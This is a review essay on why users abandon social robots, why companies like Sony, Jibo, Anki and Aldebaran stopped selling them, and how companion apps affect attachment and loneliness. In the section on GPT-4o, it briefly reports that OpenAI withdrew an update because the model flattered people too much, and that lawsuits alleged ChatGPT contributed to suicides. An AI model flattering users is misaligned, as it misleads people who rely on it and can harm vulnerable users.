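This fits the theory, but Komatsu and Yamada sorted the students by their gap after the game rather than assigning them to groups at random. A student who ended the game in a bad mood may have given the robot low marks for both ability and likability, so the gap may not have caused the dislike. People who start with an unusually high guess also tend to give an answer closer to the average the second time, whatever happens in between.

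The experiment also did not show that a more lifelike body measurably raises expectations, which is the step that matters most for designers. Students expected about as much from the Lego robot as from Aibo, though with only ten students per robot, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate difference. They concluded that people's ideas about robots vary too much for appearance alone to determine them. The 8 and the 3 in the example above are therefore assumptions about the effect of a humanlike shape. King and colleagues' study of pictured faces is better evidence that a face raises expectations.

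### Robots at home for months

Owners need more than ten minutes to discover all of a robot's limits. Fernaeus, Håkansson and colleagues (2010) lent Pleo, a robotic toy dinosaur, to six families for two to ten months. The experiences the families reported did not match the hopes that had made them want to borrow it. They expected Pleo to work as a toy, yet they constantly compared it with real pets.

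People hold toys and pets to different standards, and a robot can fall short of both. A child can leave a toy in a cupboard for a month and expect it to work when it comes out. A pet needs daily care, but it also gets to know its owner. If a robot needs attention like a pet but gives back only what a toy can, adding more functions may not be enough to meet its owner's expectations.

The largest of these studies placed 70 Karotz robots in Dutch homes for up to six months. Karotz was a 30-centimetre plastic rabbit with movable ears and a light in its belly. It responded to voice commands, read out news, weather and reminders, played the radio, and spoke random phrases that the researchers had added to make it seem more alive. De Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk published several papers on the project, so those papers do not independently confirm one another.

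De Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk collected questionnaires and interviews at six points for *Long-term evaluation of a social robot in real homes* (2016). People's ratings of the robot dropped at first and rose again later. The researchers relate the rise to the mere-exposure effect, in which people come to like something as it becomes familiar. But dropouts may account for part of the rise. The researchers recruited 21 people for six rounds of interviews and conducted 97 of a possible 126, and some participants had stopped using the robot before the end.

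The 2018 paper divides acceptance into six phases. In the first, expectation, people hear about a product and form ideas about it. Then they encounter it in person, and de Graaf and colleagues think an expectation gap can first appear here. They adopt it, adapt it to their needs, and integrate it into their routines until they hardly notice it. In the last phase, identification, it becomes a personal object that expresses something about them. People can skip or repeat phases, and they can give up on the product during any of them.

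People's priorities changed after they adopted the robot. Beforehand, they relied on their experience with other technology to imagine how they would manage it. Afterwards, according to *Long-term evaluation of a social robot in real homes*, usefulness, enjoyment, attractiveness and the sense of a social presence mattered most. The same researchers also studied people who refused or abandoned the robot, and concluded in *Why Do They Refuse to Use My Robot?* (2017) that a robot has to be enjoyable and easy to use for people to accept it at first, and useful for them to keep using it.

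This helps to explain why short experiments and home studies seemed to give conflicting results. An hour in a laboratory can test whether a robot is enjoyable and easy to use, both of which a character can help with, but not whether the robot will have a place in someone's life months later. Karotz was a demanding test of usefulness, though, because a phone or radio could already do most of what it did. The participants also hadn't bought the robot, and people who have paid for something may persist with it longer or resent it more when it disappoints them.

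Owners can also stop using a robot but still want to keep it. *The robot that stayed* followed up families who had owned Luka, a robot that reads picture books aloud to children. Scimex's *When retired robots become part of the family* reports that 18 of 19 families still had it after four years, and some were deeply attached to it, although its role as a reader had faded.

### Voice assistants

Voice assistants such as Apple's Siri had a personality but no body, and people already had them on their phones. For *Like Having a Really bad PA* (Luger and Sellen, 2016), two Microsoft researchers interviewed 14 people who considered themselves regular users of a voice assistant. Ten used Siri, five used Google Now, including two who used both, and one used Microsoft's Cortana.

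All but one user had begun by playing with the assistant, often by looking for jokes its designers had written as replies to particular phrases. Playing got people started, and most went on to use the assistant for other things, but it also gave them a false idea of its abilities. Someone who hears a witty answer tends to assume that the speaker understood the question, but the assistant had only matched a phrase. One woman was surprised that Siri kept failing to understand her, because "she nailed the jokes".

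People usually gave up on an important task after two to six failures. They seldom abandoned the assistant altogether, but kept it for simple jobs such as setting alarms or checking the weather. Most didn't trust it to phone anyone, because it might call the wrong person. Half said they didn't know what it could do. Even a few failures had lasting effects, because someone who has stopped trying a task won't notice when a software update makes it possible.

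Luger and Sellen found that people with less technical knowledge expected more at first, spoke of the assistant in more human terms, and often blamed themselves when it failed. People who understood the difficulty of speech recognition expected less and forgave more. The assistant's personality apparently gave a false impression to the people least able to correct it.

Google Now offers a rough comparison because it had much less personality. Its users described it as a tool and never as "he" or "she", and Luger and Sellen thought they understood more accurately what it could do. But only three of the 14 people used Google Now alone. One complained that it had not met even her lowered expectations, and another said he felt lost because it gave him no examples of what to ask. A personality probably widens the gap between what people expect and what an assistant can do, but speech alone can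 create that gap because, unlike a menu, it doesn't show people what is possible.

Luger and Sellen also recruited only regular users, which left out everyone who had already given up, so their interviews may understate the disappointment. Cho and colleagues (2019) followed smart speakers in homes over a longer period, and their title, *Once a Kind Friend is Now a Thing*, describes the change.

### Two coffee robots and a storyteller

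Three deployments published in 2026 can show whether the same pattern holds for newer robots. In the first, described in *Faulty Coffees*, Wilson, Robb and colleagues (2026) put a Furhat robot, which has a humanlike talking head, in the bistro of a housing complex for over-50s in Stockton, England. The residents named it Basil, after the hotel manager in *Fawlty Towers*. For five weeks it used scripted conversation to offer each participant one free coffee a day, tell them facts about the area and remind them about events such as bingo.

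The robot Basil served 44 coffees to 32 people, and only eight of them came back for a second. The number who came back is uncertain because residents lost or shared their loyalty cards. Some people said they didn't drink much coffee, and a member of staff found it quicker to make her own. The coffee was lukewarm at first, and the machine broke down in the second week. One person never got a coffee because the robot couldn't hear, and another took the cup away too early. The machine could make macchiatos, but staff said the residents knew only "two types of coffee: black and white".

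The staff thought most people had satisfied their curiosity. A resident who got a good coffee, enjoyed the experience and saw no reason to repeat it would show only a novelty effect, while one who got nothing would show only an expectation gap. Both would appear as a single visit in the robot's records, and only five residents gave exit interviews, so nobody can say which was more common.

RoboCafé used a language model to hold open-ended conversations, and 15 of its 108 customers (14%) came back, compared with 25% for Basil. This gives no sign that conversation brought people back, though the two places differed too much to show that better conversation put them off. People also talked less on later visits. The median number of utterances the system responded to fell from six on first visits to 0.5 on return visits, and the share of visits with any conversation fell from 84% to 50%.

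This looks like a novelty effect, but the third week again complicates that interpretation because return visits came later, when the robot was in task mode and ignored remarks that weren't addressed to it. Three customers also accounted for 22 of the 40 return visits, so the figures largely reflect their habits. One of those three and another customer seem to have wanted the coffee more than the conversation. The first came on 12 days and typed a different string of gibberish as a name and email address each time. The other told the robot to stop speaking, then turned off the speaker under the counter as it replied.

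Pineda and colleagues found that customers talked more when they had company, with a median of eight utterances compared with two when they were alone. However, the system couldn't tell who was speaking, and it couldn't always tell whether they were talking to it. A robot that people enjoy showing to their friends may be popular for a while without becoming part of anyone's routine.

The third robot, ELLA, told stories to ten children aged four to six in their homes for eight days, offering up to four stories a day. Parents chose four words for their child to learn, and GPT-5 used those words in stories about subjects the child liked, such as ponies or Iron Man. After each story, ELLA asked questions and used another language model to respond to the child's answers. The researchers told parents they could miss days, which makes the record of use more informative.

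On average, children used ELLA on about six of the eight days, though one used it on only two. They listened to about 14 of the 32 available stories. They recognised an average of 2.6 more of their four words afterwards than before. However, there was no comparison group, and parents or siblings were present at most sessions and sometimes helped. The children gave longer answers in the second half of the week, so they had not tired of talking to it.

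Eight days is too short to detect most novelty effects, but the parents' diaries record who started 77 of the sessions. The child started 16, parents prompted 34, and 19 were part of a schedule. If this pattern continued, a family's use of ELLA would depend largely on how long the parents kept reminding the child.

### What remains when the conversation is good

Language models remove one reason people stopped using older robots, which was that the robots ran out of new things to say. ELLA never had to repeat a story, but some parents noticed that their children slowly became less excited once the words and the structure of the stories were familiar, and sessions began to feel like lessons. People can tire of a form that stays the same, even if a model keeps producing new content. Repetition isn't always a problem, though, since another parent said that children of this age like to hear the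 same story over and over.

ELLA's worst failures often came from speech recognition, especially in noisy rooms, so families moved it to a bedroom and hushed the other children. It sometimes told children a correct answer was wrong, or said goodbye when they had asked for another story. One boy, whose request for a story ELLA had misheard, concluded that "she doesn't want to talk to me". Such errors may hurt more when they come from a humanlike robot, because a child is less likely to feel rejected by a tablet that fails to load.

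Slow responses also put people off. Children using an early version of ELLA waited about ten seconds for each reply, and many talked over it or lost interest. Faster models have largely solved that problem, but conversation still takes time. Luger and Sellen's participants used their assistants mainly to save time or keep their hands free, and someone who only wants a coffee may not want to wait through a friendly chat.

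Better conversation also can't give people more time or create a need. Parents gave lack of time as the main reason their children didn't use ELLA on some days, and making Basil wittier would not have made the residents drink more coffee.

People who do return expect the machine to remember them. RoboCafé could greet returning customers and use summaries of earlier conversations, but it recognised them on only 16 of 40 return visits. It relied on the email address they typed, because the researchers had decided not to store facial features. In *A five-case series of 18-month home use of a conversational companion robot*, researchers replaced one older person's robot with an identical-looking one. Its count of days since first activation had restarted, which confused the owner. Memory doesn't help if the system links it to the wrong person or loses it when the hardware changes.

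These robots used weaker language models than the best available in late 2026. RoboCafé, for instance, used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. A stronger model would have improved the conversation but wouldn't have helped with most of these problems.

People might keep using a companion for company, even if they would not keep using one for coffee. Some residents in Stockton needed company. The bistro staff said that these residents had no visitors and talked to people only when they came in for lunch. Wilson and colleagues had hoped that Basil would free the staff to spend more time with residents. The staff did spend more time with them, but because they had to help them use the robot. One resident said that the robot lacked human contact.

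## Why companies stopped selling social robots, 2006 to 2025

Owners have usually paid for a robot by the time they lose interest in it, so disuse alone doesn't explain why a company stops selling one. A company needs a steady supply of new buyers or regular payments from existing owners, and enough money to last until it has them. Companies stopped selling some of the best-known robots even though they had sold well.

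### Sony's first Aibo

Sony had sold more than 150,000 AIBO robot dogs when it announced in January 2006 that it would stop making them (*Sony to stop producing AIBO, the robot dog*, 2006). The models had cost between $600 and over $2,000 (Fortune, 2017). The Los Angeles Times (2006) described many owners as fiercely loyal and worried about finding spare parts.

Sony said it was restructuring and wanted a smaller robotics unit. It announced the decision to stop making Aibo just as it reported a record profit for the December quarter, according to Mail & Guardian's *Sobering Sony puts robodog to sleep* (2006), so it was not about to run out of money. But it had sold only about 21,000 Aibos a year on average. Frédéric Kaplan, who worked on Aibo at Sony's research laboratory in Paris, told Bartneck that such figures have to be compared with the PlayStation's.

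Kaplan recalled that most of the cost of Sony's robot came from selling it rather than inventing it, because Sony had set up offices, events and distribution in several parts of the world. Sony hoped that other large companies would help create a market by bringing out their own robots, but none did. The price was also hard to reduce because good motors didn't get cheaper the way computers and cameras did. Then a new American director cut projects that helped Sony's image but brought in little money.

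Sony ended Aibo while its owners still loved it, because the business was too small for a company of Sony's size, which could make more money elsewhere.

### Jibo and the smart speaker

Jibo was made by a startup with no parent company. Cynthia Breazeal, an MIT researcher who had helped found the study of social robots, launched a crowdfunding campaign for it in 2014 and raised more than $3 million. Venture capitalists invested another $60 million according to Bartneck, or $73 million according to *Jibo's goodbye* (Meekins, 2019). The company took nearly four years to deliver the robot, which then cost $899.

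In those four years, Amazon and Google had released smart speakers that answered spoken questions for a fraction of the price. Lundy Lewis, a professor who had used Jibo in three experiments, told Bartneck that once the novelty wore off, it was "sort of a fancy echo dot, but for much more money". Robert Cheek, a robotics analyst at Hyundai, pointed out that Jibo took pictures, monitored the home and talked, none of which required a motorized body.

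Jibo's maker had counted on outside programmers to expand what Jibo could do. One reviewer asked why they would write software for Jibo when it had so few owners and there were an estimated 20 million Echo devices. A speaker with many owners attracts programmers, whose work attracts more owners. Jibo arrived too late to start that process, however good the robot was.

A former vice president of design at Jibo wrote in InnovationLeader's *Learnings From the Sudden Death of the World's First Social Robot* (2019) that the company raised more than $80 million and delivered "a few hundred robots to early customers". That number may be too low, or may leave out later deliveries. Early backers paid about $700 each, so the company's $3 million campaign must have taken roughly 4,000 orders. Even if Jibo delivered all 4,000, investors had put in about $20,000 per robot.

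Kuri, a small wheeled robot with a camera, also failed, although its maker, Mayfield Robotics, belonged to the engineering company Bosch. Mayfield stopped making it in 2018. O'Brien (2019) argues in *Dreams of ubiquitous social robots still aren't coming true* that neither Jibo nor Kuri could compete with cheaper speakers that met most people's needs. Boris Sofman, the head of Anki, had told the Associated Press in 2018 that nobody could sell a robot for $800 or more if it did less than Amazon's Alexa.

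### Anki, which sold many robots

Sofman's own robots cost far less, at $180 for Cozmo and $250 for Vector, and people bought them. O'Brien reports that Anki had revenue of about $100 million in 2017 and sold more than 1.5 million products. That total includes a car-racing game, though some accounts count only robots in it. Anki had also reportedly raised over $180 million from investors, but it failed to raise the next round, and at the end of April 2019 Sofman told nearly 200 employees that they were losing their jobs.

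A hardware company with $100 million in revenue can be left with very little. If Anki kept 30% of that after paying for manufacture, shipping and the shops' share, it would have $30 million. Employing 200 people at a cost of $150,000 each a year would use all of it, leaving nothing for advertising or for the motors and moulds of the next robot. These costs are invented, but they show how a company can sell a lot of robots and still depend on investors.

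It is less clear why the investors refused. Carolina Milanesi, a technology analyst, told O'Brien that a Cozmo had sat idle on her daughter's nightstand for six months. Children are keen at first and then move on, she said, and Anki may have been unable to reach beyond the toy market. A toymaker can survive this loss of interest if it finds new children every year, but it has to keep paying for new toys and advertising to reach them.

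Vector was Anki's attempt to reach adults. Anki had successfully presented Cozmo as a toy, but it advertised Vector as "the robot to live with". Crowe (2018), in *Jumpstarting the social robotics market*, thought this was a mistake and predicted that owners would soon tire of a robot that gave fist bumps and reported the weather. Anki closed about six months later. An expectation gap could explain the closure, but Crowe had no figures for how long people used Vector, and investors may simply have been frightened by what had just happened to Jibo and Kuri. The closure also doesn't prove that people don't want social robots, since a great many people bought one.

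### Pepper and other robots at work

SoftBank sold Pepper largely to businesses, which ought to be steadier customers than children. The French company Aldebaran, in which SoftBank had invested in 2012, made the robot. According to The Robot Report, Aldebaran sold a total of about 17,000 Peppers and 20,000 of the smaller humanoid Nao across 70 countries.

Cheek told Bartneck that subscriptions to Pepper had "fallen off a cliff" because customers began to ask what the robot did for their business. He also found it plausible that SoftBank had built Pepper mainly to attract people to its phone shops, which Bartneck calls a rumour. If true, this would explain much of the decline, because a robot that attracts customers by being unusual becomes less valuable as people get used to it, even if it works perfectly.

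Aldebaran stopped making Pepper in 2020 or 2021. It cut its staff from about 360 to 180 in 2021 because demand for its robots was low, according to Eurofound's *Aldebaran* (2025). It filed for bankruptcy in February 2025 and went into receivership that June (Demaitre, 2025, *Aldebaran, maker of Pepper and Nao robots, put in receivership*). An employee representative said that the company's German shareholder, United Robotics Group, was unwilling to invest more. The Chinese company Maxvision bought Aldebaran's equipment and materials at auction for €900,000, or about €24 for each Nao and Pepper sold.

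Maxvision kept Nao, which its French subsidiary Maxtronics, founded in August 2025, continues to develop and sell. Nao's main buyers had been universities and research institutes, according to Robophilosophy. Researchers who study how people respond to robots need a robot whether or not it saves work, a reason most of Pepper's buyers did not have.

Hotels are a harder test, because a manager can see whether a robot saves work. The Henn na Hotel in southern Japan opened in 2015 with robots at its reception desk and a talking doll in each room. By early 2019 it had removed more than half of its roughly 240 robots. The dolls sometimes mistook snoring for a request and woke guests, and human staff had to step in when robots couldn't answer questions.

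### What a robot's servers cost

When Jibo's servers were about to close in 2019, a last update made the robot tell its owners, "I've really enjoyed our time together." Like Jibo, many social robots depend on cloud servers, so each one in use costs its maker money every month.

Suppose a company makes $200 on each robot after the costs of building and delivering it, and that the servers cost $8 per robot per month. After t months, the company has earned

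200 − 8t

dollars from that robot. This reaches zero at 25 months. After that, the company loses money on every owner who still likes the robot enough to use it.

New sales can hide the problem. The next table shows what would happen if the company sold 10,000 robots a month and all the owners kept using them.

| Month | Robots in use | Earned from new sales that month | Server costs that month | Total earned so far, after server costs |
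|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | $2.0 million | $0.8 million | $15.6 million |
| 25 | 250,000 | $2.0 million | $2.0 million | $24.0 million |
| 40 | 400,000 | $2.0 million | $3.2 million | $14.4 million |
| 49 | 490,000 | $2.0 million | $3.9 million | $0 |

For two years this looks like a healthy business. It then begins to lose money even though sales have not fallen, and by month 49 it has spent everything it earned. To prevent this, either sales would have to keep growing or owners would have to pay.

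If a share q of the owners pay a subscription of f dollars a month, the average robot earns

200 + (qf − 8)t

and the company can run the servers indefinitely as long as qf is at least 8. At $10 a month, 80% of owners have to subscribe. At $20 a month, 40% is enough. A company can also collect the money in advance. Sony included a three-year cloud plan when it sold the new Aibo in the United States for about $2,900. At $8 a month, three years of servers would cost $288, or a tenth of that price.

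Boredom has an odd effect on these sums. If half the owners stop using their robots after six months, and an unused robot costs nothing to serve, the average earnings become

200 − (8 × 6) − 4(t − 6)

which reaches zero at 44 months instead of 25. A company that charges only once is better off when its customers lose interest, at least until they warn their friends. A subscription reverses this, because bored owners cancel.

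Server costs are still a poor explanation for the closures. The first Aibo didn't depend on a cloud service. At $8 a month each, 4,000 Jibos would have cost $32,000 a month, a small sum for a company whose staff had grown to more than 100. Vector had been on sale for about half a year when Anki closed, far short of 25 months, and Cozmo ran from an app on the owner's phone. Salaries and hardware development must have mattered much more in all these cases.

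Cloud dependence determined whether owners could keep using their robots after the manufacturer stopped supporting them. A first-generation Aibo could keep working if its owner found spare parts. Jibo relied on cloud servers that its owners could not replace, and in 2024 the owners of Moxie, a robot for children, also faced losing the cloud service their robots needed.

### What insiders and researchers blamed

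The week Anki closed, robotics researcher Guy Hoffman drew four lessons in *Anki, Jibo, and Kuri*, an article in IEEE Spectrum. Breazeal had supervised his doctorate, and his own social robot company had closed after two years. He compared the three robots to Apple's Newton, a handheld computer that failed in the 1990s, though later designers learned from it what to build.

Hoffman mainly argues that none of the companies found a reason for people to keep using their robots. He attributes much of this to the robots' limited conversation, since they could answer one remark at a time but couldn't return to something their owner had mentioned the day before. Milanesi's idle Cozmo and the home studies also suggest that owners got bored. It is less clear that better conversation would have kept them interested, because Aibo kept some very loyal owners even though it barked instead of conversing.

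He partly concedes this in his second lesson, that the industry needs artists. Card games and soap operas are repetitive but hold people's interest for years, so a robot with good stories and characters might too. None of these companies really tried the long, scripted plots he has in mind, so their failure neither supports nor refutes his view.

Hoffman also argues that a robot's body creates emotional bonds that a voice alone can't. One podcaster choked up when Jibo said goodbye, and his partner shed a tear. Hoffman calls such reactions more than a novelty effect, but owners who had stopped using their Jibo were unlikely to talk about it on a podcast. Even if he is right, the bond forms after the sale, so it brings in more money only if owners pay regularly or buy more robots, as one fan with more than a dozen Cozmos did.

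His last lesson is that designers should lead from the start and make the robot part of a larger service, as the Echo is part of Amazon. Jibo doesn't fit the first part of this lesson well. Its former vice president describes a large design team that the rest of the company took seriously, but whose members couldn't learn fast enough because the hardware wasn't ready. They spent months moving a model of the robot by hand with a Samsung phone taped to it. Pepper and Aibo don't fit the second part well, because both belonged to very large companies.

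The former vice president blames the company's lack of a shared idea of what Jibo was. The head of product believed it was "actually alive". The product team wanted a kitchen timer because Alexa had one, while the designers wanted only features that expressed the robot's character. Production took three times as long as executives wanted. As backers and investors grew restless, the company decided to ship what it had and improve it later. The vice president left before the launch, convinced that Jibo would never get its central experience right.

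This account conflicts with the usual story about smart speakers. Lewis and Cheek thought Jibo needed more functions that a speaker lacked. The vice president thinks that Alexa was a distraction and that a social robot has only one job, "to be social in a way that people want to live with", which implies that Jibo needed fewer functions.

The other robots give the second view some support. Aibo and Cozmo were hardly useful, yet both sold far better than Jibo. A robot dog didn't answer questions, so people didn't compare it with a smart speaker. Jibo talked, which invited a comparison it was bound to lose. Kaplan thought Sony had been wise to start with a dog, because people know that dogs are clever in some ways and not in others, so a dog's shape creates roughly the right expectations. Still, Cozmo was much cheaper than Jibo and Aibo had no smart speakers to compete with, so the robots'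 functions may not explain the difference in sales.

Tomas Concha, who led the revival of Jibo at NTT Disruption, took a third position, closer to the vice president's than to Cheek's. NTT Disruption, a Japanese-owned company, bought what remained of Jibo in 2020. Concha told Bartneck that Jibo had promised too much and tried to please every member of a household, and that he would sell it to hospitals and schools instead. He had an interest in promoting the robot, but Nao's survival suggests that a narrower market was a sensible aim.

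Amro Najjar, a researcher at the University of Luxembourg, said that many founders came from universities, where success means publications and visibility, and had no training in running a business. That might explain Jibo's failure, but it can't explain Sony's or SoftBank's. Bartneck adds that NEC and Mitsubishi, both experienced industrial companies, also failed to turn their social robots into consumer products.

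It is unclear how much worse social robots did than other gadgets. A fair comparison would take every consumer hardware company founded in the same years with similar funding and count how many were still selling their first product five years later. Lists of famous closures don't provide that figure, and crowdfunded start-ups often fail whatever they make. The former vice president argues that any product without an established category is unusually risky, and cites the Newton, which had no face or character. Some of Jibo's difficulties were probably of this kind and not specific to social robots. The large companies' withdrawals are stronger evidence, because those companies could afford to continue.

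### The robots that lasted

Sony tried again in January 2018 with a new Aibo, priced at ¥198,000 in Japan, and sold 20,000 in six months. In June 2026 Sony announced that it would stop selling the robot in Japan when stocks ran out, but would keep the cloud service and repairs (CP24, *Sony discontinues Japan sales of robot puppy 'aibo'*, 2026). It attributed the decision to a "review" of its future business (Kyodo News, *Sony to end sales of aibo dog robot in Japan*, 2026). Sony planned to keep selling Aibo in the United States, but by late November the robot had sold out and was no longer in production (ABC News, *Sony's dog robot can't do chores but offers companionship*, 2026).

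The second Aibo lasted about eight years, slightly longer than the first. Cheek told Bartneck in 2020 that it was "absolutely not" a financial success. He regarded it as a marketing expense that made Sony look innovative, which Sony could afford because it hadn't staked the company on it. That kind of support can last for years, but it ends when the parent company's priorities change, as it also did for the first Aibo. Sony told AFP, in a report carried by CP24, that "the aibo business will continue", but didn't say what it would sell. Sony still repairs robots that owners have given up and places them in hospitals.

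Lovot, a wheeled robot from the Japanese company Groove X, has no practical use, and the company doesn't claim otherwise. Its founder, Kaname Hayashi, said in November 2026 that 90% of users were still active after three years (Al Bayan, *90 % من مستخدمي «لوفوت» يواصلون التفاعل معه بعد 3 سنوات*, 2026). Users interacted with it 5.6 times a day for about 9.5 minutes each time, or 53 minutes a day. He said most people stop using an ordinary entertainment robot within three months.

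If those figures are right, Lovot has largely escaped the novelty effect. But they come from the person who sells it. Lovot's owners pay a monthly fee, so those who tire of it have a good reason to cancel, and the 90% may not count them. In that case, it shows only that people who keep paying for a robot tend to use it. The 53 minutes a day may also include time when the robot merely followed someone around, which would be less impressive than 53 minutes of petting and play.

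Other companies evidently see a market for similar robots in Japan. The Straits Times' *Japan's entertainment robots diversify with AI, offer comfort* (2026) describes two that are not marketed as helpers: Casio's Moflin, which becomes more expressive as its owner pets it, and Mirumi, which clips to a bag and turns its head in response to sound or touch.

The robotic seal Paro went on sale in Japan in 2005 for several thousand dollars. Its main buyers are hospitals and care homes, which use it to calm and comfort people with dementia. Many residents can share one seal, and staff can put it away when it isn't wanted. Bartneck suggests that this market has another advantage, because a small set of repeated tricks may always seem new to people who have lost their short-term memory.

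ElliQ is the most instructive case because it talks, starts conversations and competes with the same smart speakers as Jibo did. Its Israeli maker, Intuition Robotics, sells it to older people who live alone. It looks like a small table lamp beside a touch screen, with a head that swivels and lights up but has no face. Fortune (2026) reports that it suggests exercises, reminds people to take their medicine and helps them contact relatives.

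Under ElliQ's terms, customers lease the device rather than buy it, and keep it for as long as they pay a subscription. The subscription is $39 to $59 a month on ElliQ's price list, plus a starting fee of about $250. Two years on the cheapest plan cost about $1,186, considerably more than Jibo did. But the company receives payments for as long as it runs the servers, and someone other than the user often pays. It had contracts with several state and local governments in 2023, and in 2026 Washington State agreed to cover ElliQ through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

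Fierce Healthcare's *Intuition Robotics secures Medicaid coverage for social AI robot ElliQ in Washington* reports that participants in a pilot in two Washington counties engaged with the robot an average of 60 times a day, and that 95% reported feeling less lonely. The article gives no number of participants and mentions no comparison group, and participants may have wanted to be kind about a helpful device they had been lent. The state still found the results good enough to cover the robot. Dor Skuler, the head of Intuition Robotics, said that to get this far, the company had to move from talking about what ElliQ did for older people to showing what it saved their insurers.

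The surviving robots seem to have someone who keeps paying after the first few months, whether an owner who is fond of the robot, a care home that uses it with new residents, or a state that hopes to delay the cost of a nursing home. Anki's buyers paid once, and many were children who would soon want something else. None of the other features the survivors share is enough to keep a robot on sale. Pepper had a subscription, but businesses cancelled it. Pleo looked like an animal and promised little, but Bartneck counts it among the failures.

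## Companion apps built on language models, 2017 to 2026

Many owners of home robots lost interest within months. Companion apps, most of which have no physical body, have kept people interested for much longer, but one of the most popular still went bankrupt.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Of those, 331 (75%) were still using the app. The true share is probably lower, because people who had given it up had less reason to answer another survey. The study also began with existing users, so it missed people who tried the app once and left. But those who stayed seem to have become more attached. Among the 331, the number who described their chatbot at least partly as a companion rose from 173 to 217. By contrast, RoboCafé's returning customers talked to the robot less.

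A 2025 survey cited by Zhang and colleagues found that about three-quarters of American teenagers had tried an AI companion, and more than half used one at least a few times a month. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) reports that companion apps' mobile revenue was $150 million in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times the figure for the same quarter of 2023. There is little good data on how much time people spend on these apps. The blog RoboRhythms, which is a weak source, reports that Character.AI's users average around two hours a day, which would be more than most social apps get.

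### Why people keep talking

Replika, one of the earliest companion apps, came out in 2017. Its maker, Luka, reportedly began it as a memorial to a dead friend of co-founder Eugenia Kuyda. The early versions relied on scripted lines, and Luka later added the language model GPT-3.

Each time a user writes, a typical companion app now sends a language model a description of the character, some saved facts about the user and the latest part of the conversation. The model then writes the character's next line and can respond to whatever the user brings up. The saved facts let a conversation continue from the previous one, and users who switch to a rival app have to start again.

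People can also choose the character. Users wrote most of Character.AI's characters, so someone who tired of one could open another or write a new one. The children who listened to ELLA got used to the form of its stories, but a companion app's user can change the form by typing a sentence.

A weakness of this design is that the character depends on the model, the description and the saved facts, and the company can change any of them overnight.

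### Lost memories and changed characters

In *Companion AI and Ethical Design*, Vidler and Middleweek (2026) used complaints to find out what people expected of Replika. They searched posts and comments from 2017 to the start of 2021 in Replika forums on Reddit for words that suggested faults or intimacy, and found 14,081 matches.

| Fault | Posts and comments |
|---|---|
| Technical faults, such as failed logins | 3,126 |
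| Odd or scripted-sounding language | 2,868 |
| Failure to follow the context | 1,800 |
| Lost progress or memory | 866 |

Some companions kept asking about relatives who had died, or forgot the name of the user's partner. In December 2020 an update erased companions' history with their users. The number of posts tripled, and Vidler and Middleweek compare users' reaction to bereavement.

They also emphasize that half of the 14,081 posts contained intimate language, such as "I love". But their search included posts with either intimate words or faults, and most of the posts with intimate language reported no fault. Only 976 posts contained both, about 12% of the roughly 8,000 that mentioned a fault. "I love" can also refer to a new feature. Most of the complaints may therefore have been ordinary complaints about software, and a smaller group of people may have been truly upset.

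The data end before language models became common in these apps, so the complaints about scripted language are probably out of date. Forgetting is harder to eliminate, because a model can use only what the app saves and sends to it.

Luka upset many more people in February 2023, when it removed erotic role play from Replika. Some users felt that their companion had become a different person. A month later, Luka restored the feature for people who had joined before the change. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues, found that users who thought their companion's identity had changed were more likely to mourn the old one and to value the new one less. In another study, users of companion apps said they felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend.

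People can react this way to an assistant not sold as a companion. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the earlier GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested that the new model was colder, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It permanently retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite a campaign called #keep4o. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but with hundreds of millions of users, that could be several hundred thousand people.

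GPT-4o had no face or invented life story, but its users had become attached to the way it wrote. This suggests that strong attachment does not require a drawn or physical body. The same warmth had already caused trouble in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered people too much. Several families later sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to suicides.

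### Do companions make people less lonely?

De Freitas and colleagues reported several experiments in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024). Talking to a companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. It also reduced loneliness in a week-long study. Much of the benefit seemed to come from feeling heard.

People can feel better after a conversation and still be just as lonely a month later. Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano tested a longer period by randomly assigning 183 people to chat with a companion or play word games every day for 21 days. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the companion had no overall effect on loneliness or on people's relationships. Four weeks after the study, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. This is evidence against the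 idea that everyone who tries a companion gets addicted, though people who seek one out may respond differently from those assigned to one.

The largest of these trials, by researchers at MIT and OpenAI in 2025, followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Neither assignment had a significant effect on loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

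People who used the chatbot more did worse on all four measures. But the researchers did not randomly assign how much people used it, so people who were already lonely may have talked to it more. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so the trial couldn't show whether having one is better than having none.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day, and blocked more than thirty services to enforce this. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. With a difference that small, a random person from the two-week group would be less lonely than a random person from the one-day group about 53% of the time. The two-week group also saw more people in person, and some said they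 had asked friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked an AI.

The participants knew what they had given up, which may have influenced their answers. The difference was still there two weeks later, at 0.16, but only 442 people answered that survey. The effect on general well-being was not significant.

Relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in the conversations the researchers collected, so these were not companion users. If the result holds, some of the loneliness that people blame on companions may come from having a machine that answers questions, whether or not it has a personality.

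Zhang and colleagues found a similar link to time spent with other people among Character.AI users. Those who used it more intensively at the follow-up spent less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being. The two links had strengths of −0.17 and about 0.14, in standard deviations. Multiplying them gives

−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

so a user whose use was one standard deviation more intense would have well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower by this route. That is tiny. The direction is also uncertain, because the researchers measured all three things in the same survey, and someone who loses touch with friends may turn to a chatbot.

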